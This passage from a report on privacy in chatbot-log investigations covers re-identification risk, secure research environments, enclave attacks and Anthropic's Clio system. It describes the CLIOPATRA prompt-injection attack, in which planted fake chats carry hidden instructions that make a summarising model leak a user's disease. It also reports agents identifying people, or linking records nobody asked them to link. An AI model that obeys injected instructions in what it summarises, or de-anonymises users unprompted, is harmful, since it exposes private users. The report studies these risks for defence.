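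The ChatGPT test is the closest to a harm investigation. Ko and colleagues masked names, email addresses and file paths, but the agent still named one person by combining an employer, a research topic, a rough location and some dated events. That person belonged to the researchers' own group and had a public career history, so the result may not apply to a teenager who has never published anything. Most of the other conversations led the agent only to a broad group of people.

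Users are easier to identify from long logs than from short ones. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people across film forums on Reddit, with the attack set so that 90% of its matches were correct. They matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A user who has confided in a chatbot for months has probably revealed many more than ten facts.

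Li reported the attack to Anthropic the day after the interviews were released. The company replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, and some may have taken that as a promise of anonymity. A consent form for donated chat logs should state plainly that readers might identify the donor.

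### Reasons to doubt the numbers

Most of these tests used people who were easy to find. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their real names, and the people behind the invented interviews had introduced themselves to the public. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates may be too high for people who try to stay anonymous. Ko and colleagues say their case studies show that identification can happen but can't establish how often.

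The samples are also small. Even if Li's 24 scientists had been a random sample, six successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 10% and 47%.

Apparent matches often turn out to be wrong. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier attacks and calculated that researchers had verified only about 23% of suspected matches. In one case, a team compared 15,000 hospital admissions with a marketing database and found 20 apparent matches, only two of which were correct. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* notes that some famous attacks, including the one on AOL's data, succeeded against records that nobody had properly de-identified.

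Those older studies mostly used tables with a few facts about each person. A long chat log gives an attacker many more details to check against a candidate, so wrong matches should be easier to rule out. The cost of identifying people has also fallen. Lermen and colleagues argue that their agents use the same clues as a skilled human investigator but make it affordable to pursue hundreds of people.

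Contracts address the risk better. A data agreement can forbid researchers from identifying anyone, and a protective order adds the threat of court penalties. These are effective safeguards when access is limited to a few approved researchers who could lose their careers for breaking the rules. But they don't stop someone who obtains a leaked copy from identifying people, and a researcher who breaks the rules in private might not be caught.

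A ban should also cover the software researchers use. Ko and colleagues gave AI agents two small tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether writing reviews predicted spending. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 77% of cases, although nobody had asked it to. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to 7%, so researchers who analyse logs with an agent should tell it to protect privacy.

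### When the story is already public

Many harm investigations begin with an event that reporters, lawyers or relatives have already described. An attacker can then start from a known person and look for the matching log. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013), the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney used this method on hospital records. She compared newspaper stories about people in hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults, with a state database of about 650,000 hospital stays that contained no names. Branson and colleagues count 35 suspected matches, eight of them verified. The other 27 may also have been correct.

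Deaths are particularly easy to match because they leave public records. El Emam, Dankar and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*, studied a Canadian database of suspected drug reactions. They concluded that re-identification was demonstrably plausible only for patients who had died, whose records an attacker could compare with obituaries.

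Chat logs from a lawsuit are especially easy to identify because the court papers may quote them, as the Raine family's complaint does. A reader could recognize a published "de-identified" copy of Adam Raine's log by searching for one sentence quoted in the complaint. Removing his name would not hide his identity, so the investigator should ask what else the log would reveal, and about whom.

Naming the user also exposes other people in the conversation. In the invented example from the previous section, Dana is staying with a sister. If Dana's obituary named the sister, a reader would know who "Person F, my sister" was and could connect her to anything Dana had written about the sister's marriage or health. An investigator has to test whether a reader who knows who the user is can identify the friends and relatives. If so, the investigator should remove their private details, even when the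 family is happy to have the user named.

It may also become easy to identify the user from a previously anonymous chat log after the family sues or a newspaper reports the story. Li makes a similar point about scientists whose papers had not yet appeared.

People who knew the user can recognise them without any publicity. *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework* distinguishes facts that anyone can look up, such as a postcode, from those that relatives, neighbours and co-workers know, such as medical history and the dates of important events. Chat logs contain many facts of the second kind. But acquaintances also make mistakes. In a British test that Branson and colleagues cite, 61% of claims to have recognised oneself or a relative were correct, compared with only 36% of claims to have recognised a neighbour.

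### Unknown users in a large sample

Most people in a large sample, such as the 20 million conversations in the copyright case, have no news story about them that could be matched to their chats, and many have no public profile that fits what they typed. Someone looking for a friend's conversations can't be sure the sample includes them. And if only one 43-year-old vet from a certain town appears in the sample, the town may still have four others.

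An attack that works well on easy targets can produce mostly wrong names in such a sample. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of users whom the attacker could find in the outside source. T is the share of those users whom the attack names correctly, and M is the share it names wrongly. F is the share of all other users to whom it wrongly gives a name.

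A hypothetical attack gives the correct name for 50% of users who have a match in the outside source (T), the wrong name for another 5% of them (M), and a wrong name for 1% of users who have no match (F). If every user has a match, its precision, or the share of its identifications that are correct, is 91%. If only 100 of 10,000 users have a match, it names 50 people correctly and 104 wrongly, so its precision falls to 32%.

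An attacker can respond by keeping only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find about 9% of the users with a match, with 90% of its answers right, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. To achieve this, the method could falsely match no more than about one in a million users without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such users, far too few to measure an error rate that low, so their test provides little support for the estimate.

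A low identification rate can still affect many people. If an attacker could identify the writer of one conversation in 1,000, they could identify the writers of 20,000 conversations in a sample of 20 million. In a public release, that would be a serious breach, even though almost everyone in the sample would remain unidentified.

### Running a test before release

Privacy specialists in Britain call a planned attempt to re-identify people a motivated intruder test. The intruder is determined but has no specialist knowledge, and spends a few hours on each record. Branson and colleagues ran such a test on an anonymised report about a trial of prescription eye drops. A separate company used death records, social media, information requests and other sources to try to name the 500 American patients.

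The test found six possible matches, all with low confidence, and took an average of 24.2 hours for each. The matches came only from death records and social media. This is good evidence that careful editing can protect people in a clinical report, but the test took place before AI agents could do the search, and eye-drop patients say much less about themselves than chatbot users do.

For a chat log, the test could work like this:

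1. The investigators fix the exact version they plan to release and decide who will receive it.
2. They recruit testers who have never seen the original. One tester works as a stranger. Another receives a few facts that a colleague or former partner would know.
3. The testers record every name they suggest, the evidence for it and their confidence, from 1 (a guess) to 5 (certain).
4. The person who holds the key to the pseudonyms checks the names and reports only how many were right, so that the testers don't learn who the user is.
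5. The team repeats the test with several AI agents, running each one more than once.

The team has an advantage over most published studies because the key holder knows who the real user is. The team should also include a few logs from volunteers who agree to let the testers try to identify them. If the testers can't identify any of the volunteers, their failure to name the real user is weaker evidence that the user can't be identified.

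Agents need closer supervision than human testers. Wen and Li told their models not to identify anyone, and most of the answers didn't include a name. In 37% of those cases, the model's searches had already found the right person. The team should inspect the searches as well as the answers, and shouldn't treat a refusal as proof that the log is safe. Another company's model, or one without the same restrictions, may give the name.

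The test itself can leak private details, because an agent sends fragments of the log to a search engine. Running the model on the team's own computer reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The testers should leave out the most sensitive passages unless they are needed, and the user or family should agree to the test first.

It takes less work to have a model rate each log for risk, as *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* did on a scale from 1 to 5. This can help researchers choose which logs to test, but a rating is only the model's estimate of whether an attack would work. The paper also rated only the users' messages, and a chatbot's replies can repeat a name or town that someone has removed from those messages.

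The team should decide in advance what result would stop the release. Existing standards limit the chance that an attacker who has narrowed the field picks the right person:

| Highest acceptable chance | People who must fit the description | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | Common advice for releasing data, used in *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of anonymisation tools |
| 9% | About 11 | European Medicines Agency and Health Canada, for clinical trial data |
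| 5% | 20 | The UN's humanitarian affairs office, for personal data |

Five people fit the description of the user in the town of 200,000, so that user would pass the first standard but fail the other two. For a log about suicidal thoughts or violence, a limit of 20% seems too high. The limit should also apply to the most identifiable person in a collection, because a collection with a low average risk can still include a few people who are easy to identify.

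Even if testers identify nobody in 300 conversations drawn at random from a sample of 20 million, as many as 200,000 conversations in the sample could still be identifiable. Wrong identifications can also cause harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but Wen and Li's models chose another answer, they usually named a specific stranger. In a real case, that stranger might be accused over someone else's violent messages.

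These percentages are irrelevant to the log of a publicised incident, where the chance of identification is close to 100%. The full text should stay private unless the user or the family has agreed to release it under the user's real name and the investigators have protected the other people in it.

If any other log fails the test, the team can remove more detail and test it again. Sometimes the identifying facts are also the evidence, as when a chatbot gave advice about a particular hospital admission. The team should then publish its findings without the log and let other researchers check the log under controlled access.

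## Working inside a secure environment

A secure research environment lets investigators read chat logs that are too revealing to send them, but they can take away only results that a checker has approved. Because the text stays inside the environment, the editor can keep dates, places and illnesses that would have to be removed from a published copy. Hospitals and statistics offices have run such systems for years, but no AI company appears to offer one where outside researchers can apply to read chatbot conversations. The best evidence of how a company might run one comes from the machines that OpenAI set up for its opponents in the copyright case.

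### The Five Safes

Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s for researchers using confidential survey data. It breaks the decision about access into five parts.

| Part | What to ask about chat logs |
|---|---|
| Safe projects | Would the study benefit the public, and does it need the text at all? |
| Safe people | Have the researchers had training, signed an agreement and disclosed any ties to the company or a lawsuit? |
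| Safe settings | Can anyone copy the text or open it from an unapproved computer? |
| Safe data | What could a reader still learn about the user and other people after de-identification? |
| Safe outputs | Could the published results expose anyone? |

"Safe" is a matter of degree, and strong controls in one part can make up for weakness in another. A long chat log will always rate poorly on safe data, so an investigator who wants to keep the dates and places has to accept a stricter setting and stricter checks on results. But a locked-down computer doesn't protect a user whose former colleague is one of the approved researchers, so the host should ask researchers to stop reading and report it if they recognise someone.

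### From application to result

OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying the health records of about 58 million people in England, shows how tight the controls can be. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built it in 2020 to study Covid-19. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that supply software to family doctors. A researcher writes a program and tests it on made-up patient records, and the platform then runs it on the real ones. The researcher sees only summary results, such as tables and charts, which two trained checkers review before release. The platform publishes a log of every program it runs.

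This works well for counting, but nobody can use it to read what a patient said. A closer model for chat logs is the Clinical Record Interactive Search system at South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust. Approved researchers can search and read clinicians' notes about psychiatric patients after software has masked the names. Researchers need a formal arrangement with the trust, and a patient-led committee reviews their projects. The notes stay inside the trust's network.

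An environment for chat logs could combine features of both:

1. A committee reviews the project. Its members include people who have used chatbots in a crisis or lost a relative who did.
2. The host prepares only the logs that the project needs, replaces names with pseudonyms and keeps the key on a separate system.
3. The researchers test their software on invented conversations.
4. They sign in to a virtual machine, a computer simulated on the host's servers. It has no internet connection and blocks copying, printing and downloads.
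5. The system records every search and every conversation that a researcher opens.
6. The researchers ask to release a table, a quotation or a piece of code, and a checker approves it, changes it or refuses.
7. When the project ends, the host closes the accounts and keeps a frozen copy of the data for an agreed period, so that others can check the work.

Query logs help to catch a researcher who looks up an ex-partner's nickname, but not one who photographs the screen or remembers what they read. A supervised room makes photography harder, but researchers have to travel to it.

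The lack of an internet connection also rules out some common methods. The studies of delusional conversations used commercial models to label hundreds of thousands of messages, which required sending the text over the internet. Inside the environment, researchers would need a model that the host can run on its own machines. They should check that model's labels against human judgements before relying on them, because the error rate measured for Gemini or GPT is a poor guide to another model's.

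### Checking the numbers

Suppose researchers want to publish how many users with suicidal thoughts were told by a chatbot to keep them from their families. They ask to release these invented figures:

| Age | Users | Told to keep it secret | Users, after the check | Told to keep it secret, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 64 | 3 | 65 | 7 or fewer |
| 18–24 | 212 | 19 | 210 | 20 |
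| 25 and over | 431 | 28 | 430 | 30 |
| Total | 707 | 50 | 705 | 50 |

The checker here follows OpenSAFELY's usual practice of suppressing counts of seven or fewer and rounding the rest to the nearest five. If the other figures stayed exact, a reader could work out the suppressed 3 by subtraction (50 − 19 − 28 = 3). After rounding, the reader can tell only that the number is between 0 and 6. The checker also has to look at earlier releases, because subtracting one table from another can expose a small group even if each table is harmless on its own.

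The rule protects the privacy of three teenagers, but it also hides what may be the most important finding in the table. Small counts are dangerous in health statistics because they can identify someone, yet in a harm investigation they may also be the first sign of a serious fault. The researchers could merge the two younger groups and report about 20 cases among 275 users, though this would obscure that some of the users were children. It would be better to state in words that the chatbot gave this advice to at least one user under 18, if the checker is satisfied that nobody could work out who it was.

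Counts of a model's behaviour in tests don't need the same protection as counts of people. If investigators replay one message 500 times and get a dangerous answer three times, the three answers don't correspond to three people. A checker who automatically applies the rule against releasing small counts would withhold that number even though it identifies nobody.

### Quoting without exposing the user

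Quotations are harder to check than tables because a reader can search for the exact words. Joseph Reagle tested this in *Disguising Reddit Sources and the Efficacy of Ethical Research* (2022), using 22 research reports that had disguised posts from Reddit. He found the sources in all three reports that quoted word for word, and in 11 of the 19 that had reworded the posts.

Private chats are harder to find because most are not online. But users post screenshots, lawyers quote logs in complaints, and in 2025 Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations that people had shared by link. Someone with a leaked copy can also search that. The table shows how a checker might handle Dana's fictional conversation from the section on de-identification.

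| In the log | In the published report | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "priya found my pills on tuesday and rang dr okafor" | Someone had discovered the user's medication and contacted a doctor. | The user's own phrasing could be searched for |
| "Don't call Priya tonight, Dana." | The chatbot advised against phoning that person. | The sentence names two people |
| "I understand you better than she does." | Quoted exactly | The wording is the evidence, and it repeats nothing personal |
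| "If it gets worse, call 988." | The chatbot gave a US crisis line to a user in England. | The mismatch matters more than the wording |

A chatbot's words are usually safer to quote than a user's, but chatbots often repeat what people tell them, so the checker should compare each quotation with the user's earlier messages. A colleague can test a paraphrase by searching for it inside the environment and seeing whether the original comes up. Typing the original into a public search engine would send private text to another company.

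Readers also have to trust the researcher's paraphrase. For example, "The chatbot advised against phoning that person" could describe a gentle suggestion or a threat. A second researcher should compare the paraphrase with the log and confirm it is fair before the checker releases it.

### What a hardware enclave adds

A hardware enclave is meant to hide the data even from the machine's administrators. The processor encrypts whatever the protected program stores in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data.

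Before sending anything to the enclave, the data's owner needs to know which program is running there. Remote attestation provides the proof:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program when it loads. Changing any part of the program changes the fingerprint.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The data's owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program they have already inspected.
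4. If both are correct, the owner sends the enclave the key that unlocks the data.

A family could use a secure enclave to have a chat log analysed on a rented server without letting the server's owner read it. An enclave gives less protection when an AI company hosts its own users' logs, because the company already has them. Attestation could still provide evidence that the company ran the researchers' program unaltered, but it wouldn't show that the company had supplied all the relevant logs.

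Attestation also can't determine whether a person should be allowed to read a chat. The processor would attest to a program that counts referrals to a crisis line and releases only the total, but also to one that displays every conversation on a researcher's screen. Someone still has to decide which program to approve, who may use it and what information may leave the secure environment.

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves. Each uses a small device that sits between the processor and a memory module.

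| Attack | Equipment | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50, for the older DDR4 type of memory | Read and changed protected memory on Intel's SGX system, and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000, for DDR4 | Extracted the key that SGX uses for attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, for the newer DDR5 | Extracted attestation keys from newer Intel and AMD systems, which also allowed forged proofs for Nvidia's protected AI chips |

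The attacks exploit a trade-off in how the chips encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. An attacker who watches the memory can recognise repeated values, and one who can redirect memory accesses can put old data back. Encryption that avoided this would take more memory and slow the machine down.

AMD had issued a firmware fix for an earlier attack, BadRAM, which researchers published in December 2024. The fix checks the memory when the machine starts. Battering RAM gets past such checks by behaving normally at startup and interfering later. When the 2025 attacks came out, Intel and AMD said their products weren't designed to withstand this kind of physical tampering, and neither released a patch that stopped all three. Intel said an integrity-checking mode on some newer server chips gives extra protection against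 redirected memory. The Battering RAM researchers said a full solution would require redesigning memory encryption.

Enclaves are still useful against hackers who break in remotely and administrators who never touch the hardware. But a company under investigation owns its servers and could attach a device to one to steal its attestation key. With that key, the company could produce convincing proof that a program had run in an enclave when it hadn't. Investigators who rely on attestation should ask for machines in a building that the company doesn't control.

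Stronger encryption could eventually leave a company with no readable chats to host for researchers. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes plans for client-side encryption, which would keep ChatGPT messages unreadable even to OpenAI. The details will matter, because the model still has to process the text. But if the company could no longer read stored chats, investigators would have to get them from users.

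### What platforms and AI companies have tried

Meta has more experience with secure research environments than any chatbot company. Its Content Library covers public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers apply through the University of Michigan, which reviews the applications, so Meta doesn't choose the researchers. They run larger analyses in a secure environment managed by Meta or the university. But the library leaves out private messages, which are the closest thing on those platforms to a conversation with a chatbot.

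For a group of studies on the 2020 US election, outside academics designed experiments using Meta's private data and had the final say over the papers, while Meta's staff handled the raw data and ran the analyses. Michael Wagner, an academic the project had brought in to observe it, described the arrangement in *Science* in 2023 as "independence by permission". The academics could publish what they found, but they depended on Meta to tell them what data existed.

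That dependence had already caused trouble in 2021, when Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its US users. An Italian academic had noticed that the figures didn't match a report the company had published, and nothing inside a secure environment would have revealed the error.

The nonprofit OpenMined makes software designed to let outsiders study a company's data without receiving it. The researcher writes code using a mock dataset, the company reviews the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher gets the result. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner describe how researchers used the software to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. Another pilot, with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic, explored how to test a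 model in an enclave while each side kept its material secret from the other.

These pilots show that remote auditing is technically possible. But a company that reviews each piece of code can see what the researchers suspect, and can delay or refuse a request that might embarrass it. The approach also doesn't help researchers who need to read whole conversations, because a company that approved a program to print them would be handing over the logs.

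The best-known study of ChatGPT data did not let anyone read the conversations. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, used software to sort about 1.1 million de-identified conversations by topic. They then compared the results with users' jobs in a "data clean room". Harvard explains that an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* adds that the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. That threshold suits a study of the labour market, but it would hide nearly every incident discussed here.

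No comparable scheme for reading chatbot logs seems to have opened in 2026. In August, the Center for Humane Technology was still asking researchers what data they needed so that it could propose a design. It wants AI companies to build a shared system for querying all their data, but concedes that this depends on whether they are motivated to. One of its models is the European Genome-phenome Archive, which holds genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies and gives access only on strict consent terms. That could work for donated logs, which come with a consent form, but most ChatGPT users have never signed one.

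### The inspection machines in the copyright case

In 2024, The New York Times and the Daily News wanted to find out which of their articles OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI said the training data, at several hundred terabytes, was far too large to hand over, and set up computers on which the publishers could search it. The publishers describe a single room with OpenAI-provided laptops in San Francisco, where neither of the two law firms involved had an office.

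The machines were set up to search training data, so this case isn't direct evidence of how a company would treat researchers reading chats. But the incentives are similar, because OpenAI was running the computers that other people were using to look for evidence against it.

The two sides gave their accounts in a joint letter to the court, which News Plaintiffs filed in November 2024. The publishers lost their work later that month. OpenAI has since published its own version of what happened.

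| Dispute | The publishers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Nearly a dozen in the first week, with many hours of lost access | The publishers' consultants overloaded the system with badly formed searches |
| Software | OpenAI refused some packages, delayed others and installed some incorrectly | It installed hundreds of tools; other requests were irrelevant or named software that doesn't exist |
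| Searches | OpenAI shut down searches that were still running | It provided on-call support and offered to run some searches itself |
| Delay | Agreeing the rules took months | The data was ready in June, and the final rules were much like those it had first offered |
| Erased work | Engineers wiped all the programs and search results on one machine | A change that the Times requested removed the folder structure from a temporary drive; no data was lost |

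OpenAI's explanation for the interruptions is plausible. It told the court that several other groups of plaintiffs had used the system smoothly, and that the disruptions stopped once the publishers managed their searches better. But a system built for heavy searching should prevent one badly written query from shutting everyone out. The inspection was slow and laborious, taking 27 person-days in under four weeks by the publishers' count, but it was still useful, since they had found millions of their articles by then.

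OpenAI's and the publishers' accounts of the erased work differ less than they seem to. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) reports that file names and folders disappeared from one of two virtual machines on 14 November. OpenAI is probably right that the training data was unharmed. It says the Times only had to run its searches again, and that the publishers shouldn't have stored results on that drive. But without the names and folders, the publishers couldn't use the recovered files to show how OpenAI had used particular articles. They said they had to recreate their work from scratch, which an academic with a small grant might not have been able to afford.

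Neither account suggests that OpenAI destroyed the work on purpose, and a neutral host could have made the same mistake. But people would have had less reason to suspect a neutral host. When a company loses the notes of researchers who are investigating it, outsiders can't easily tell an accident from obstruction.

In a later dispute, the publishers spent months trying to get 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. In May 2026, after the court had ordered OpenAI to produce them, the company told the publishers that the conversations had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. The publishers reply that OpenAI either didn't know they were there or had concealed them. If OpenAI's statement is correct, its opponents' experts could have accessed all 78 million while the company was arguing that giving them 20 million would invade users' privacy. A list of what was on the machine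 would have served both the investigators and the users better.

The publishers also say that OpenAI told them it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. A researcher who finds a column of numbers beside a suicidal message needs to know whether the numbers are safety scores, lengths or something else. A researcher who guesses wrong could falsely accuse the company or miss a real failure.

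These problems suggest what researchers should ask for before they agree to work on a company's machines:

- a full list of the datasets, with an explanation of every field
- an agreed list of software, installed and tested on dummy data before the project starts
- nightly backups of the researchers' code and results
- notice of any change to the machines, and a record of changes that the company can't edit
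- extra time if the system fails, and an outsider who can settle disputes quickly

The publishers could complain to a judge. In July 2026, in their sanctions motion, they asked the court to make OpenAI pay for the time their lawyers and experts had spent on the machines. Researchers using a voluntary scheme would have only the remedies in their contract.

### Who should host

The host can be the AI company, a university, a regulator or a separate organisation that all sides trust. Each has a different weakness.

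| Host | Independence | Cost | Freedom to publish | Risk of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Weakest, since it controls the data and the machines | Lowest for researchers; no transfer of data | Depends on the contract and on wanting access again | No new copy outside the company, but more people with access |
| University | Good, unless the company funds the work | High for secure staff and computers | Usually strong | A new copy, often with a smaller security team |
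| Regulator | Independent of the company, but not of government | Public money | Open investigations may delay it | A new copy in the hands of the state |
| Trusted third party | Depends on who funds and governs it | High at first; several companies could share it | Can be written into its founding rules | One collection from several companies would be a tempting target |

Company hosting has a privacy advantage because nobody has to copy millions of conversations elsewhere, but it also lets the company watch the investigation. In the copyright case, the publishers objected that agreeing on searches with OpenAI would expose their lawyers' work. OpenAI (2025) called the objection vague and replied that both sides had used such methods for months. Researchers investigating harm would have a similar concern, because a company that saw repeated searches for one phrase could prepare its public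 response or quietly fix the fault before the findings appeared.

A regulator can compel a reluctant company to cooperate, and European regulators already vet researchers under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. But a government collection of private chats might alarm users more than a university's would. The law would have to bar other agencies from using the collection, and people who fear the police or immigration authorities may not believe that the ban will last.

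For a single incident, a university or hospital that already runs a secure environment is probably the best choice. One log is small, the family can consent, and the host needs no new equipment. For a large sample, one compromise, based on OpenSAFELY, is to leave the data with the company that holds it while an outside body controls access. Most OpenSAFELY research poses little risk to the companies that store family doctors' records, but an AI company could lose lawsuits because of what researchers find. The outside body would therefore need to administer the machines, hold the query logs and check the outputs itself. The company could comment on errors and security risks within a fixed time before publication, but could not veto publication.

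### What investigators still cannot do

Investigators in a secure environment can read a conversation with its dates, places and medical details largely intact. They can see that a chatbot gave Dana a foreign crisis line, or that its replies changed the week after an update. This detail is the main advantage over a published log, and also the main intrusion. OpenAI argued in its December 2025 filing that details of someone's finances or immigration status stay private even after the name is removed. It cited an appeals court ruling that a protective order was inadequate because "it would not stop the initial disclosure".

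The judge in OpenAI's case didn't accept that the ruling applied to chats people had voluntarily sent to the company, but the ruling's reasoning accurately describes what secure environments can do. They make it harder for a reader to pass the text on, but a stranger has still read it. That may be the harm that matters to someone who confided in a chatbot believing no person would ever know.

Investigators normally can't contact the users whose chats they read, so they can't ask what a user meant or what happened next. Pseudonyms hide who the users are, and an unexpected message about a private conversation could frighten the user or alert someone else in the home to it. Investigators may also come across someone who seems to be in immediate danger, though in old logs the danger will often have passed. Before the project starts, the host should decide who will assess such cases, who can look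 up the person and when to call for help.

Permission to read a chat log doesn't cover the user's medical or police records. Each type of record needs its own legal basis, and a hospital may refuse access even when the AI company agrees. If permission is granted, someone outside the research team can match the records using real names and return them under the pseudonym used in the chat log. The host should then assess the combined file, because combining records adds a risk of re-identification that wasn't assessed when the chat log was approved.

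Open replication isn't possible, since a sceptical reader can't download the conversations and repeat the analysis. The researchers can publish their code, their instructions for labelling messages and a set of invented examples. A second team can then apply to use the frozen copy, if the host still has it. A user who deletes a chat may reasonably expect it to disappear from that copy too, and if it does, the second team will be working with slightly different data. The host should record how many conversations it has removed, so the team can tell whether a different result might be due to the missing logs.

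## Measuring harms without reading the conversations

A company can show how common a harm is by having software label the conversations and releasing only totals or summaries. This intrudes on users much less than letting strangers read the text in a secure research environment. Of an investigator's three tasks, it suits estimating a rate and, less reliably, finding a pattern, but it can't verify a single incident. Someone also has to check that the software labels conversations correctly, which usually means reading some of them.

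### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind belongs to Anthropic. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it turns a large sample of conversations into short descriptions:

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, with an instruction to leave out private information.
2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar answers into clusters.
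3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "writing assistance" to something narrower.

Suppose an analyst used Clio to group conversations by what the user wanted, and Dana's invented conversation was among them. It might end up in a cluster called "Support during a personal crisis", which wouldn't show that the chatbot had told Dana not to phone Priya. To find that, the analyst would have to ask specifically whether the chatbot discouraged contact with other people. Even then, Clio would keep the cluster only if enough other accounts had similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge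 that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. It may be less accurate in harm research, because recognising a topic is easier than judging whether a reply was manipulative. Anthropic warns against citing the Clio paper's accuracy figures for questions about a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state.

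Anthropic's safety staff can run Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and can trace the results to individual accounts. They can therefore find a particular user's conversations, while outsiders see only results with those privacy protections applied.

### An attack on Clio

Most of Clio's privacy protections depend on language models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used their own copy of the system and made-up medical conversations to test whether an attacker could override those instructions. The attacker knew a user's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the user's disease.

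The attacker wrote 49 fake chats mentioning the known details, so that they would be grouped with the user's chat and the cluster would reach the minimum size of 50. The fake chats also contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the disease. With Claude models running the copy on about 1,000 chats, the attack found the disease in 39% of cases, while guessing from the known details was right in 22%. A more cautious version gave an answer in only 17% of cases, but those answers were all correct. When the sample grew to 100,000 chats, the cautious version worked for only 2% of users, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

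These runs left out Clio's final privacy check, which the researchers tested separately and found unreliable. One of the researchers, Peter Kairouz, works at Google and helped develop a competing method.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An outsider wouldn't know the researchers' question or the dates of the sample, and the fake chats would have to be picked at random from a huge number of conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher who helped design the study, or an acquaintance of that researcher, might know both. In its published analysis, Anthropic considers fake chats and dishonest researchers separately, so it doesn't really answer this objection. The risk to an ordinary user still seems small because the attack takes so much effort, but Anthropic can't put a firm limit on that risk.

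### Letting outsiders choose the questions

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which the company let three outside groups use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. A Stanford laboratory studied how people work with Claude, an Oxford laboratory studied how they feel while using it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of the text.

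The researchers wrote their own questions and tested them on WildChat. Anthropic then ran the questions on its users' conversations and reviewed every cluster before handing over the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. The company could object to findings for reasons of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but not because they were embarrassing. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

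This gives outsiders more freedom than a report in which the company asks and answers its own questions. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, and none of them was investigating suicides or delusions. A group looking for evidence against the company would be a harder test of the arrangement.

The pilot also showed that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. Some questions worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which contain less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic also found that if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one, however minor. Summaries may then exaggerate the fault, so that legal guidance, for example, can become "uncredentialed legal advice".

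Anthropic advises researchers not to use the size of a cluster to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and a conversation about several subjects goes into only one of them. Researchers can use clusters to identify which harms to look for, but to estimate how common a harm is, they need a classifier, a program that checks whether each conversation meets a fixed definition.

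### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. The program adds random noise, so the same data can produce slightly different results. The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A program M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results S:

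Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold in both directions. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If δ is zero and ε is 1, including a particular conversation in the data can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. The table shows how far one published result could raise that estimate, and how much noise a simple count needs.

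| Epsilon | Largest change in the likelihood of a result | Typical noise in a count | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | About 14 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | About 1.4 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | About 0.1 | 99% |

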